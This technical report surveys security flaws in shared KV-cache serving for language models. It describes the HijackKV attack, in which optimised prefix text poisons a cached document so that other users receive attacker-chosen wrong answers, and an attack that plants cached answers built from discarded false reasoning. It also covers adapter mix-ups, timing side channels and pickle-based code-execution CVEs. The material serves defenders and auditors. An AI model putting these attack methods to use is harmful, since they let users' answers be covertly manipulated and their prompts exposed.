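Developers first treated the reuse of cached text in a new context as an accuracy problem. In *CacheBlend*, Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) give the example of two passages, one with Lionel Messi's World Cup goals and one with Cristiano Ronaldo's. If the server computes the passages separately, the second passage's key-value states contain no information from the first. When asked how many more goals Messi had scored than Ronaldo, a model using the joined caches gave a rambling response that didn't answer the question.

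Their system, CacheBlend, repairs the joined cache by recomputing part of it:

1. It loads the stored states of each chunk and rotates the keys to match their new positions.
2. In the early layers, it computes fresh states in the new context and compares them with the stored ones.
3. It selects the tokens whose states differ most, about 15% by default, and recomputes only those in the remaining layers.
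4. It uses the stored states for all other tokens.

The first token of an answer arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than with a full prefill, and quality fell by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*EPIC* (2024) describes a simpler rule, which recomputes a fixed number of tokens (fewer than 32) at the start of every chunk except the first. Models pay unusually strong attention to the opening tokens of a text, and a chunk computed alone has its own opening tokens, which draw attention away from the rest. EPIC was up to three times faster than CacheBlend, with accuracy at most 7% lower. *Irminsul* (2026) disputes the reasoning behind this rule. In two of the three attention designs it covers, the strong attention went to the start of the whole prompt, not the start of each chunk, so Irminsul skips the recomputation for later chunks.

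Both repairs leave most of the stored states in place. That is fairly safe if the server computed each chunk with no text before it, as EPIC does and as *QCFuse* (2026) describes for systems that prepare a document collection in advance. But Yao and colleagues' system also saves the states of new chunks it computes while answering a request, and those states depend on whatever the sender put before the chunk.

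### A harmless document after an attacker's text

Suppose a shop's chatbot adds company documents to each customer's prompt, and the server caches each document as one chunk:

| | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's request | Shop's instructions | Attacker's text | Refund policy |
| Customer's request | Shop's instructions | Delivery terms | Refund policy |

The attacker copies the refund policy and sends it after some text of their own. The server computes the policy's states with the attacker's text in front, then stores them under a lookup key that depends only on the policy's text.

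Later, a customer asks how long they have to return a coat. With prefix caching, the lookup for chunk 3 would fail because its key also depends on chunk 2, and the engine would compute fresh states. With position-independent reuse, the lookup succeeds and the engine loads the states from the attacker's request. The model might then answer 10 days, although the policy allows 30.

The customer's prompt contains nothing the attacker wrote, and the stored states are intact, so neither a prompt filter nor a checksum would catch the change.

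### HijackKV

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published HijackKV, an attack that uses this weakness to make a model give a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can't read or change the cache, the model or anyone else's prompt. They need to know that the service reuses chunks in new positions and shares them between users, and they need a document that other users' prompts are likely to contain. In most of the tests, the attacker has a copy of the service's model, but in a harder version they have only a different model.

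The attacker picks a document, a question and a wrong answer, then uses their own copy of the model to search for a short text to put before the document. For each candidate text, the search program computes the document's states with the candidate in front, then discards the candidate's own states. It measures how likely the model is to give the wrong answer from only the document's states and the question, and tries to make that answer as likely as possible. The chosen text looks like gibberish, but only the attacker's request contains it.

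The search makes a large difference. In one comparison, the optimised text always produced the chosen answer, while an ordinary passage of false information did so 23.5% of the time and a random text never did.

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 200 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD, which cover general knowledge, and from MedQA and PubMedQA, which cover medicine. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B. Another language model generated a plausible wrong answer to each question. The attacker's cache provided 30% of the context in the user's prompt, and the simulated server recomputed 10% of the reused tokens.

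The table gives averages over the three models and four collections. The accuracy figures come from runs without an attack.

| Tokens recomputed | Normal accuracy | Chosen wrong answer under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 96% |
| 10%, at random | 69% | 90% |
| 10%, by EPIC's rule | 74% | 87% |
| 10%, by CacheBlend's rule | 75% | 88% |
| All (no reuse) | 79% | Not applicable |

Recomputing a tenth of the tokens restores most of the lost accuracy but removes little of the attacker's influence. The paper's headline success rate of 94% counts any change in the answer. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases, averaged over the four table rows with cache reuse.

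### How much recomputation stops the attack

The follow-up tests used Llama-3.1-8B and HotpotQA. When the attacker's cache supplied 10% of the user's context, the attack still succeeded 71% of the time against CacheBlend's rule and 53% against EPIC's. When it supplied half, the rates were 99% and 96%. Zhang and colleagues call this share of the context a hit rate, but it doesn't measure how likely a user's request is to find the attacker's entry, which was assumed in the tests.

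Recomputing more tokens helped, though slowly:

| Share recomputed | Accuracy with CacheBlend's rule | Attack success: CacheBlend | Attack success: EPIC | Attack success: random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 89% | 85% | 94% |
| 30% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | 38% | 49% | 31% |

Recomputing 30% of the tokens brought accuracy close to the 73% measured without reuse, but the attack still worked about 70% of the time. An operator who used accuracy to decide how much to recompute would therefore stop too early. When 20% or more of the tokens were recomputed, choosing them at random blocked the attack better than either published rule. The published rules select tokens that matter for accuracy, and these are evidently not always the ones that carry the attacker's influence.

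Zhang and colleagues then tried recomputing the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. Recomputing 20% of the tokens this way reduced the attack's success to 49.5%, compared with 73% for a combination of the CacheBlend and EPIC rules, but took 15% more computation. Recomputing 80% reduced success to between 11% and 13%, but took about three and a half times as much computation as recomputing 20%, which removed most of the benefit of reuse. Attackers can prepare for this defence by including recomputation in their search. In the tests, this raised success by up to 19%, even when they guessed the server's settings wrongly.

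RobustKV and CachePrune, two existing defences that remove suspicious parts of a cache, did worse. Even when they deleted half of the cached tokens, the attack succeeded 79% of the time. With ordinary cache compression, it succeeded 97% of the time on average, because compression keeps the states that receive the most attention, including the attacker's.

### Long conversations and other models

Zhang and colleagues put unrelated text between the reused document and the question to imitate a conversation that changes subject. The attack succeeded 55% of the time on average with 1,024 tokens of unrelated text and 47% with 2,048. The influence therefore weakens but can last through several exchanges, though the test used filler text rather than real dialogue. Rewording the questions had little effect, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time across five paraphrases of each question.

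The attack was much less precise when the attacker had the wrong model. Texts optimised on Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on other models, averaged over the four reuse methods:

| Model attacked | Answer changed | Chosen answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 16% |

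Someone without the right model could thus spoil many answers but dictate fewer than half. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models represent text too differently from the model used for the search. That doesn't explain why Llama-3.2-3B gave the chosen answer most often, though it is slightly less accurate than Qwen3-4B on the same questions. Belonging to the same model family may also matter.

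### Reasoning that the system discards

The model itself can also generate the attacker's text. Zhu and colleagues describe an attack on systems that save the cached states of old answers and load them for similar questions to let the model build on earlier work. These systems compute an answer's states after the reasoning that led to it, then delete the reasoning and keep the answer.

The attacker uses the chat interface to make the model reason from a false version of the task. For example, the model might reason that a program should sort numbers in descending order when the real task is to sort them in ascending order. The model then writes a short answer that contains the wrong program but not the faulty reasoning. If the attacker saves this answer, its cached states can influence someone else's request.

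Zhu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on hard science questions and two sets of programming tasks. They first reused the states for the same question, then let the system retrieve states for related questions. The ranges cover the three models:

| Task | Success on the same question | Success on related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science | 46–79% | 20–24% |
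| Short programs | 40–71% | 37–46% |
| Programs that use software libraries | 61–77% | 16–28% |

The science results for related questions are weak evidence of an attack. Each question has four options, so a model guessing at random would pick the attacker's option 25% of the time. The programming results are more convincing because a model is less likely to produce the specified fault by chance. However, the store contained only poisoned entries, and the system loaded the three most similar ones for each question. A real store would also contain genuine answers, which the system might load instead.

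The saved answer also gives the wrong result openly, so the discarded reasoning doesn't explain the whole effect. To separate the two influences, Zhu and colleagues computed the key-value states for the same answer with and without the reasoning before it. The attack worked better when the reasoning was included, for every model and task tested.

In a cleaner test on Qwen2.5-7B, only the discarded text differed, and the retained text named neither of two possible answers. When the researchers edited the retained states according to that difference, the model's preference shifted towards the answer in the corresponding discarded text in 83 of 96 cases. The test measured relative probabilities rather than written answers, but it supports the claim that deleted reasoning can leave specific information behind.

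A common detector of prompt injection (hidden instructions in text) flagged only 1% of the saved answers. The detector doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so this result is weak evidence about whether a service could catch the attack. Testing the saved programs on the original task might expose many of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues also ran HijackKV on their tasks, with a limited search. It succeeded between 2% and 68% of the time, and their own attack did better in eight of nine comparisons. Their attack took about 10 seconds to prepare each time, compared with 800 seconds for HijackKV. HijackKV's near-perfect results on short factual questions therefore may not carry over to harder tasks.

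### Products that reuse chunks

The open-source cache store LMCache includes CacheBlend. An operator has to switch it on, according to LMCache's *CacheBlend* page, so a default installation isn't exposed to this attack. Unified Cache Management (UCM), another open-source project, has its own version, in which keys start afresh for each chunk and so don't depend on the preceding text, according to UCM's *CacheBlend* documentation.

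LMCache can reuse states that it computed in another context. An example on LMCache's *Blending* page, which documents an older version, stores three chunks from one prompt and reuses them in a different order. Chen (2026), in *Accelerating OpenClaw Agents with CacheBlend*, computes a document's states with one user question before it, then reuses them in the conversation's second turn, where a different question precedes the document. The share of the prompt that came from the cache rose from 48% with prefix caching to 98%, and the wait for the first token fell from 4.1 to 2.3 seconds.

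There is less evidence that services share such chunks between tenants. LMCache's *Overview* says one server can supply several vLLM instances from a common cache, but the operator decides whether those instances serve different customers. The page mentions the cache salt as a way to limit each group's storage, but doesn't say whether different salts prevent chunk matches.

Zhang and colleagues point out that vLLM shares caches between users by default and that Cloudflare and IBM use it. But vLLM's default is exact prefix reuse, which is safe by their own argument. They name no service that combines CacheBlend with sharing between customers.

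Before publication, the researchers contacted the founders of a startup that sells position-independent reuse and arranged further discussions about safer designs. They don't name the company or report its response. The description fits Tensormesh, which supports LMCache and whose team introduced CacheBlend. The developers don't appear to have replied publicly, and LMCache's *CacheBlend* page has no warning about untrusted text.

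### What the simulated caches leave untested

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own cache system and added the recomputation rules from CacheBlend and EPIC. They didn't attack LMCache or the published EPIC software. The difference matters most for EPIC, which processes each chunk separately through an explicit caching request, so an attacker can't put text before the chunk. The EPIC figures measure how well its recomputation rule removes the influence of earlier text from a chunk that some other system cached with that text before it.

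The simulations also don't test whether an attacker can store the document before another user does. A popular document will probably have genuine states in the cache already, while an obscure one may never appear in another user's prompt. Zhang and colleagues think the best targets are moderately shared material, such as a team's code files or the instruction files that agents load. An attacker could time the service's replies to find out whether a document is already in the cache. In a preliminary test, this method was 81.4% accurate with one request, but the request may store genuine states for the document and prevent the attack.

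Neither group replayed real traffic to measure how often a planted entry would reach another user before the server evicted it. Zhu and colleagues also built their store of poisoned answers in advance. In a separate test, they showed that chatting could produce suitable pairs of reasoning and answer, but they didn't test a complete attack, from the attacker's first message to another user's wrong answer.

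The main HijackKV tests also favoured the attacker by requiring answers of one to three words, without explanation. Such a short answer leaves the model no room to reread the document and correct itself. The attack succeeded 95.5% of the time in a programming test, but success only required the model to begin its code with nonsense. HijackKV has not been tested on inserting a subtle error into a long, otherwise correct answer.

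An operator could prevent this attack by computing the cache for each shared document on its own before any user sends it, or by fully recomputing a chunk whenever its words match but the text before it does not, as KVBoost requires. The first option keeps most of the speed but can lower accuracy, while the second saves no computation on that chunk.

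## Source-code audits of shared cache keys

Two prompts with identical tokens can still need different cached states, as the earlier case of mixed-up adapters showed. In September 2026, Song and colleagues traced such mix-ups to the connector between the engine and the shared cache tier. An engine such as vLLM keeps different configurations apart in its own memory, but the connector's cache key omits some of the details that distinguish them. The researchers call this provenance-blind reuse, where provenance means the model version, adapter, number format and tenant under which a worker produced the state.

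### One prompt under two adapters

Suppose an operator runs two vLLM workers with the same base model and one shared store. Worker 1 uses adapter A, worker 2 uses adapter B, and each receives the same long prompt.

1. Worker 1 finds no match in its own memory or in the store, so it computes the prompt's states with adapter A.
2. It keeps a local copy under a key that includes adapter A. Its connector also writes the states to the store, under a key computed from the tokens and the model's name.
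3. Worker 2 looks in its own memory for the prompt under adapter B and finds nothing.
4. Its connector computes the shared key. The tokens and the model's name are the same as before, so the key is too, and the store returns the states from adapter A.
5. Worker 2 skips prefill for those tokens and generates the answer with adapter B.

Neither worker reports an error. If both requests had gone to one worker with no shared tier, its local cache would have kept them separate.

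The answer will often read normally. This is likely because, according to *LRAgent*, a proposal for agents that share a base model, most of the cache comes from the base model and should be nearly the same under every adapter. Prompts shorter than one chunk are unaffected because the connector stores only complete chunks, which held 128 tokens in some of the tests.

### The fields in each key

Song and colleagues read the source code of three vLLM connectors: LMCache's, vLLM's own filesystem store and vLLM's integration with Mooncake. The table draws on their audit and on vLLM's published code for the filesystem store.

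| Part of the shared key | LMCache | Filesystem store | Mooncake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, including image hashes | yes | yes | yes |
| Model name | yes | no | not specified |
| Number of GPUs sharing the model, and the worker's rank among them | yes | no | not specified |
| Number format of the cache | yes | no | not specified |
| Adapter | no | no | no |
| Weight precision | no | no | no |
| Weight version | no | no | no |
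| Cache salt | no | no | no |

The audit describes all three connectors as limiting reuse to one named model, but the filesystem store's code doesn't support that description. It names each folder with an MD5 hash of the tokens and any image hashes, and checks only whether the folder exists. A server running one model could therefore find files saved for a different model that splits text into the same tokens. A comment in the code describes the connector as a simple debug implementation, so its flaws are weak evidence about production services.

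LMCache accepts an optional tag that could separate requests, but the tag must be passed outside vLLM's standard request record. One deployment guide for a shared store tells operators to change its namespace whenever they change the weights, their precision or the adapters. This step would be unnecessary if the key already contained these fields.

Song and colleagues blame the design rather than a mistake in one connector, since three independently written connectors leave out the same things. Each connector identifies states by their tokens so that any worker can find them, and information that isn't in the tokens gets lost. Song and colleagues confirmed the problem by running LMCache and the filesystem store, but only read the code for Mooncake.

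### What the wrong states did to the answers

The runtime tests covered vLLM 0.9.2 and two releases of SGLang, with 12 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One server process filled the store under one configuration. A second process then sent the same tokens under a different configuration, and a counter inside the engine recorded how many tokens were loaded from the store instead of computed. The researchers compared the second process's answers with those the same configuration gave without the store.

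| What differed | Task | Accuracy without the store | Accuracy with the wrong states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short film reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter | 200 longer film reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight version, 0.5-billion model | 300 film reviews | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version, 32-billion model | 300 film reviews | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Weight precision, 7-billion model | 200 film reviews | 97% | 97% |
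| Number format of the cache | Reasoning questions | 94% | 0% |

The researchers made the adapter test deliberately severe by training one adapter to label reviews correctly and another to swap the labels, so the two disagreed on every review. Of the 100 short reviews, 32 labels changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Less opposed adapters also interfered with each other. With one adapter trained on English and one on French, all 30 prompts loaded the wrong states and 25 answers changed, but the test had no correct answers to grade them against.

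A further experiment suggests that the cached states are the cause. The researchers kept the model, adapters and reviews the same and varied how much of the prompt came from the other adapter's cache. Accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when a quarter of the prompt came from that cache, and larger shares made little further difference.

The harm from reusing states across weight versions depended on the model and the task. On vLLM, reuse was about equally common at every model size, but the accuracy loss shrank from 14.3 percentage points in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest, and the 1.4-point loss could be chance. The versions in these tests had opposite labelling rules. When a published base model filled the store for its instruction-tuned version, 18 of 20 prompts loaded the wrong states, but accuracy was 94% with or without them. An ordinary update may therefore do much less harm than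 the tests with opposite rules suggest.

Compressing one worker's weights to 8 bits changed the wording of answers without clearly lowering accuracy. Of 40 answers, 34 changed, and some differed on facts. But on a task of finding details in a memo, all 60 answers remained correct.

The fall to zero occurred on SGLang, whose shared key left out the cache's number format. BF16 and FP16, for example, divide their 16 bits differently between exponent and fraction. The bits that mean 1.0 in BF16 mean 1.875 in FP16, and those for 0.1 mean about 1.45. A worker that reads one format as the other gets badly distorted numbers. In some tests, the model didn't complete its response, so an operator would probably notice this failure sooner than a mixed-up adapter. LMCache's key includes the number format, which prevents this error on vLLM.

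### How often workers would load the wrong states

The wrong states can affect an answer only if a worker reads from the shared store, which it doesn't do when it has the prompt in its own memory. Song and colleagues set up two extreme cases using workers that differed in weight precision. Workers loaded the wrong states for 167 of 200 requests when one configuration had already stored every prompt opening, and for 3 of 200 when each configuration had a worker with a full local cache.

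They then ran four workers and varied the number of different system prompts. When the router spread requests evenly, the share of requests with the wrong states rose from 3% with 8 prompts to 16% with 128. When the router always sent a given prompt to the same worker, the share stayed at zero until the prompts no longer fitted in local memory, and reached 4% with 128.

Restarts during a model update were the worst case. A new worker has an empty local cache, and in one test all 100 of its requests loaded states from the old version. Accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% when the key included the model version. All workers ran on single machines, and no public traffic records include provenance, so how often this happens in real services is unknown.

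### What a missing salt reveals

A missing salt lets one tenant's request reuse another tenant's cached states. If the tokens and the model configuration match, those states are correct for the request, so the answer doesn't change, but the reuse reveals that the other tenant sent that text.

To demonstrate this, the researchers had a victim send a salted prompt to one engine. The attacker, who didn't know the salt, used a second engine connected to the same store and measured only the wait for the first token of each reply. A short wait suggested that the store already held the prompt. The attacker always identified the victim's prompt from a list of up to ten candidates, and did so 93% of the time from a list of 100, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

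The attacker's list must already include the right prompt, so the method can confirm a guess but can't reconstruct unknown text. Heavy load on the store also hid the timing difference. But the attacker didn't need to share an engine with the victim, and the attack worked even though the victim had used the option that vLLM offers against such timing attacks.

A lost salt could contribute to tampering if the service had another flaw. For example, HijackKV works only if the attacker and victim share cached chunks, which a salt applied by the shared tier would prevent. Song and colleagues did not test such a combination.

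### An attacker who chooses the adapter

Ordinary requests and valid settings can trigger the adapter failures without an attacker. Song and colleagues tested accidental mixing, not an attack, so any claim that someone could cause the failures on purpose is an inference.

A service might let customers upload adapters for a common base model and store everyone's key-value states in a shared cache whose keys don't identify the adapter. An attacker could train an adapter to favour a particular error, then use it to process the opening of a prompt that other customers use. The service would store the resulting states, and another customer's request with the same opening could load them. The attacker would need neither a hash collision nor write access to the store.

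Some of the measurements make this plausible. On the longer film reviews, 28.5% of answers switched to the label that the first adapter had learned. Baser and colleagues found that models refused less when they answered from a weakened model's cache, which also supports it. An adapter trained to influence other customers' answers might do so more effectively than one trained only to swap labels.

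The attack would also face obstacles. The attacker would have to send the exact opening before anyone else, because the store returns whichever entry a worker wrote first. The victim's worker would also have to lack a local copy. If a service loads only its operator's adapters, the attacker couldn't choose one. Weight versions had little effect on the largest model, which suggests that large models may resist the attack, though the researchers didn't test adapters at that size.

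### The provenance contract

Song and colleagues propose a rule for shared keys, which they call the KV provenance contract. For a sequence of tokens x and two configurations c₁ and c₂, it requires:

- if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂);
- if c₁ and c₂ may not share, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

The first condition prevents a request from loading states that its own model would not have produced. The second covers the salt, which is for tenants who don't want to share states even when those states match.

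Their implementation lists the adapter, salt, weight precision, weight version and, where the existing key lacks it, number format. It hashes the list and mixes the result into the connector's key. Each entry starts with its length, because otherwise an adapter called "ab" with the salt "c" would produce the same hash input as an adapter called "a" with the salt "bc".

Every worker must also use the same identifier for the same thing. In vLLM, each adapter has an integer ID. The documentation says this ID must be unique but notes that the software doesn't enforce it, and an operator can load new weights under an existing ID. If ID 1 refers to a French adapter on one worker and a legal adapter on another, adding the ID to the cache key wouldn't separate their cached states. If two workers give the same adapter different IDs, they can't share cached states that they should.

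On SGLang, the researchers identify each adapter by a fingerprint of its contents. On vLLM, they use its name, which is the same on every worker but doesn't change when someone replaces the adapter's weights. Their vLLM version would probably still mix up an old and a new adapter with the same name.

Store and lookup must derive the same key, but in vLLM they happen in different places. The scheduler looks up the prompt before prefill, and the worker saves the states afterwards. If only the scheduler included the adapter in the key, it would search for the tokens plus the adapter while the worker saved the states under the tokens alone, and the two would never match. The answers would stay correct, but every request would run a full prefill without reporting an error. The implementation prevents this by passing the same description to both the scheduler and the worker.

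With the new keys, vLLM loaded no tokens from the wrong configuration in any of the five kinds of mismatch, and matching requests still reused their full prefix. The researchers also wrote a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports any that alters the states but not the key. It found a position-encoding setting they had deliberately left out of the key. But it tests only the settings someone gives it, so it can't discover a dependency nobody thought of.

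### The cost of separate entries

The extra hashing had no measurable effect on time to first token when the store held a match. The time fell by 0.30 milliseconds on vLLM and rose by 0.34 milliseconds on SGLang, while repeated runs of the same test differed by about 3 milliseconds. Fingerprinting a 40 MB adapter took about a second the first time.

The new keys take more storage because each configuration needs its own entry, whereas the old keys let configurations share entries and so gave requests the wrong states. For the same 12 prompt openings, one configuration took 214 MB and four took 856 MB. When the entries no longer fit in a fixed amount of space, the wait for the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

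### What later releases changed

SGLang had fixed part of the problem by version 0.5.20, the newer of the two releases tested. In version 0.5.8.post1, a request with a different salt reused 1,024 of another tenant's cached tokens, but in 0.5.20 it reused none. Version 0.5.20 also adds an adapter identifier to the key, and two adapters with opposite labelling rules no longer affected each other in 200 reviews. But that identifier comes from the adapter's name and location, so when the researchers replaced the weights in place, the new adapter reused the old one's cache for all 5,376 prompt tokens. The key still omitted weight version, weight precision and number format.

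The findings are less clear for vLLM because the runtime tests used version 0.9.2, and vLLM has since reached 0.29.0. According to vLLM's release notes, version 0.20.0 began passing the salt to LMCache when LMCache runs as a separate server, which is the setup vLLM's documentation recommends for sharing caches between engines. Cao (2026) confirms in *Encrypting KV cache at rest using LMCache* that the salt now separates entries in this setup. The setup should therefore protect operators against the salt failure, but the older connector, which runs inside the engine, is still available. According to LMCache's guide to storage quotas, requests without a salt all go into one default group.

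The new arrangement exposes the salt, because LMCache puts it unencrypted in the name of each object in remote storage. If a service lets customers choose their own salts, someone who can list those names could presumably copy another tenant's salt and share that tenant's cache. Cao acknowledges that the names reveal which tenant stored what, and suggests replacing the salt with a pseudonym in future.

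vLLM's *MooncakeStoreConnector Usage Guide* describes a Mooncake connector that uses vLLM's block hashes. These include the adapter and the salt, so the connector probably keeps cache entries with different adapters or salts separate. The hashes may still omit the weight version and precision, because a single engine runs only one set of weights and doesn't need to record which. Nvidia's Dynamo also includes the salt and adapter name in its block hashes, but it computes them with XXH3, a fast non-cryptographic hash.

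The adapter problem was known before the audit. In 2024, vLLM users reported a possible conflict between prefix caching and multiple adapters. In 2026, someone asked LMCache's developers to add the adapter to the cache key, and the request was "closed as not planned". Projects also use that label for inactive requests, so the developers may not have deliberately refused it. Song and colleagues record no response from the maintainers to their own findings.

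## Security advisories and documentation for cache transfer and offloading

A correct cache key gives no protection if someone can change the states stored under it or replace them in transit to another machine. Whether an outsider could do this depends on which machines can connect to the storage and transfer software and what that software checks. Serving projects document some of this, and vulnerability records provide further details.

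### The path of one request

Consider a vLLM service that uses Mooncake both to send KV caches between machines and to store them. In the setup that vLLM's *mooncake connector usage* describes, a proxy receives each request and passes it to a prefill machine and a decode machine. *KV Cache Storage & Sharing with MooncakeStore* adds a shared store, which the prefill worker reaches through a second connector. A request then goes through four steps:

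1. The proxy sends the prompt to the prefill worker over HTTP. Anyone else who can reach the worker's HTTP server can send prompts too. An API key protects only some of the server's addresses. According to vLLM's *Security*, others let a caller run the model, or even replace its weights, without a key.
2. The prefill worker computes the states and writes a copy to the store, where other workers can read it. vLLM relies on the network to keep everyone else out.
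3. The prefill worker also sends the states directly to the decode worker. vLLM doesn't encrypt this traffic, so someone on the network path could read it, and someone who can intercept it could change it.
4. The decode worker loads the states and writes the answer. vLLM's security guide describes no check that these are the states the prefill worker computed.

The vLLM guide describes all communication between machines, including KV transfers, as insecure by default and instructs operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Much of this communication uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere and, for performance reasons, have no authorisation protocol. If the operator uses Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, vLLM treats the whole Ray cluster as a single trust domain, so anyone who can run code in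 it is fully trusted.

Data centres commonly rely on network isolation, which works as long as every machine inside is trustworthy. If an attacker takes over one machine, vLLM's documented defaults do little to stop the attacker from connecting to the others. Isolation is also harder to maintain in a design like *Prefill-as-a-Service*, which sends caches between data centres. Operators who need encryption have to add it outside vLLM. The guide suggests IPsec, which encrypts traffic between machines, or proxies that identify each other by certificate (mutual TLS).

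vLLM can load new adapters while it is running, but this is off by default, and the guide advises against enabling it for services open to untrusted clients. To use the malicious adapter that Song and colleagues' findings make plausible, an attacker would therefore need a service whose operator ignores this advice or installs customers' adapters in some other way.

The table compares the documented protections for KV transfers. The LMCache and Mooncake entries come from the vulnerability records discussed below. "Undocumented" means that vLLM's security guide doesn't cover the point, and "not checked" doesn't indicate whether a protection exists.

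| Software | Peers authenticated | Traffic encrypted | Received states checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Not in PyTorch's messaging; undocumented for KV connectors | Not by default | Undocumented |
| LMCache | Not on the standalone server's port up to 0.5.5 | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mooncake | Not on the TCP data port before 0.3.13 | Not checked | Not checked |
| SGLang | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
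| Nvidia Dynamo with NIXL | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| llm-d | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Dynamo and llm-d, an open-source project for running models on Kubernetes clusters, can both use vLLM as their engine. When they do, vLLM's advice about isolated networks presumably still applies to the engine's own ports.

vLLM's guide warns that vLLM loads the contents of its cache directories without cryptographic integrity checks. The warning is easy to misread because these directories hold compiled code and similar files, not KV blocks.

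### Direct memory access between machines

With an ordinary network connection, software on the receiving machine reads each message and decides where to put the data. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) bypasses this software and lets one machine's network card read or write the other machine's memory without using that machine's processor. This suits KV caches because they are large and already in the right format, and Mooncake uses it to avoid extra copies.

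The receiving program controls access by registering a region of its memory:

1. It tells its network card which addresses the region covers and whether other machines may read it, write to it or both.
2. The card returns a 32-bit number called a remote key.
3. The program sends the key and the region's address to its partner, usually over an ordinary connection.
4. Each later RDMA request includes the key and an address. The card rejects the request if the key is wrong, the address lies outside the region or the region's permissions don't allow the operation.

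These checks keep a partner out of the rest of the machine's memory, but one region may hold the KV caches of many users. The card doesn't check what a partner writes there, and the processor can't inspect the data as it arrives. The key isn't a strong secret, because standard RDMA packets carry it unencrypted. The ordinary connection used to exchange keys therefore needs protection too. A mutual TLS proxy would not protect the RDMA traffic itself, which bypasses the software the proxy works through.

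The direction of the transfer affects how much a compromised worker could do. When the prefill machine pushes states to the decode machine, as in Mooncake's original design, the decode machine has to accept writes, so a compromised prefill worker might overwrite other users' blocks in the same region. When the decode machine fetches the states, as with vLLM's NIXL connector, the prefill machine only needs to allow reads. A compromised prefill worker could still supply false states for its own requests, but could not write to the decode machine's memory. vLLM's security guide doesn't cover RDMA keys or permissions, so it is unclear whether vLLM limits access this way.

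Mooncake can also send data over ordinary TCP connections, where software rather than a network card must enforce the limits of a memory region. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103764* (2026), a copy of the official record, reports that before version 0.3.13, Mooncake's transfer engine used the memory address in an incoming message without checking it. Anyone who could connect to its data port could read and write the process's memory without logging in. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

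Of the flaws discussed here, this one comes closest to letting an attacker alter arbitrary cached states without first running code on the machine. Mooncake keeps KV blocks in main memory, so an attacker could in principle read the memory to find a block and then write different states over it. But the record mentions only reading KV caches, prompts and secrets, and corrupting memory as a step towards running code. It describes no test in which anyone changed a model's answer. OffSeq lists a second Mooncake flaw from the same day, a high-severity missing authentication check.

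### Code execution through transfer services

Most of the serious flaws in this software arise because a service decodes pickle data from anyone who connects. Pickle is a format that Python programs often use to turn objects into bytes. Pickle data can include instructions that run when the data is decoded, so anyone who can connect to the service can run code on it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, strongly discourages using the format for this reason.

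vLLM's Mooncake integration had two such flaws, which Averlon's *CVE-2025-29783* and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) describe. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) covers another in PyNcclPipe, a vLLM component that sends KV caches between GPUs on different machines. In October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed one in LMCache, as reported in The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026).

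| Flaw | Exposed service | Affected versions | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | vLLM's Mooncake integration | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.7.3 | 9.1 | 0.8.0 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | vLLM's Mooncake integration | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 10.0 | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | PyNcclPipe, with vLLM's old V0 engine | vLLM 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 9.8 | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2026-105192 | LMCache's standalone cache server | LMCache 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 9.8 | 0.5.6 |

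The first Mooncake fix was incomplete. An operator who upgraded to vLLM 0.8.0 because of the flaw rated 9.1 was still exposed to the one rated 10.0 until version 0.8.5. Both flaws affected only servers that used Mooncake, but the vulnerable service there listened on every network interface.

The PyNcclPipe flaw undermined the network isolation that vLLM's developers ask for. They meant the service to be reachable only through a private address chosen by the operator, but PyTorch opened one of its sockets on every interface. Three parties independently reported the problem, and OSV records that vLLM now limits the socket to the chosen address. The developers chose not to fix a similar flaw in the V0 engine's communication between machines and told users to rely on a secure network, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*. They considered the fix too invasive for an engine that had been off by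 default since version 0.8.0.

LMCache's standalone server is safer by default because it accepts connections only from its own machine. Operators have to change that setting to share a cache between machines, so the flaw mattered most where LMCache served as a shared tier for a whole fleet. LMCache's Kubernetes example listened on every network interface, and its official container images ran the process with full administrator rights. OffSeq records that version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a safer format, limits the examples to the local machine and drops the administrator rights.

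Other engines had similar flaws in their disaggregated serving code:

- LMDeploy could run an attacker's code through the connector between its engines. According to VulnCheck's *lmdeploy remote code execution via unsafe pickle deserialization*, the addresses that set up these connections required no login unless the operator had configured API keys. *CVE-2026-76850* adds that the connector checked the type of each message only after decoding it, which was too late to stop the code from running.
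- LightLLM had a flaw in its link between prefill and decode in versions up to 1.1.0, rated 9.3. According to DEV Community's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026), a blog post, the software refused to run on a local-only address, so operators couldn't avoid the exposure by keeping it off the network.

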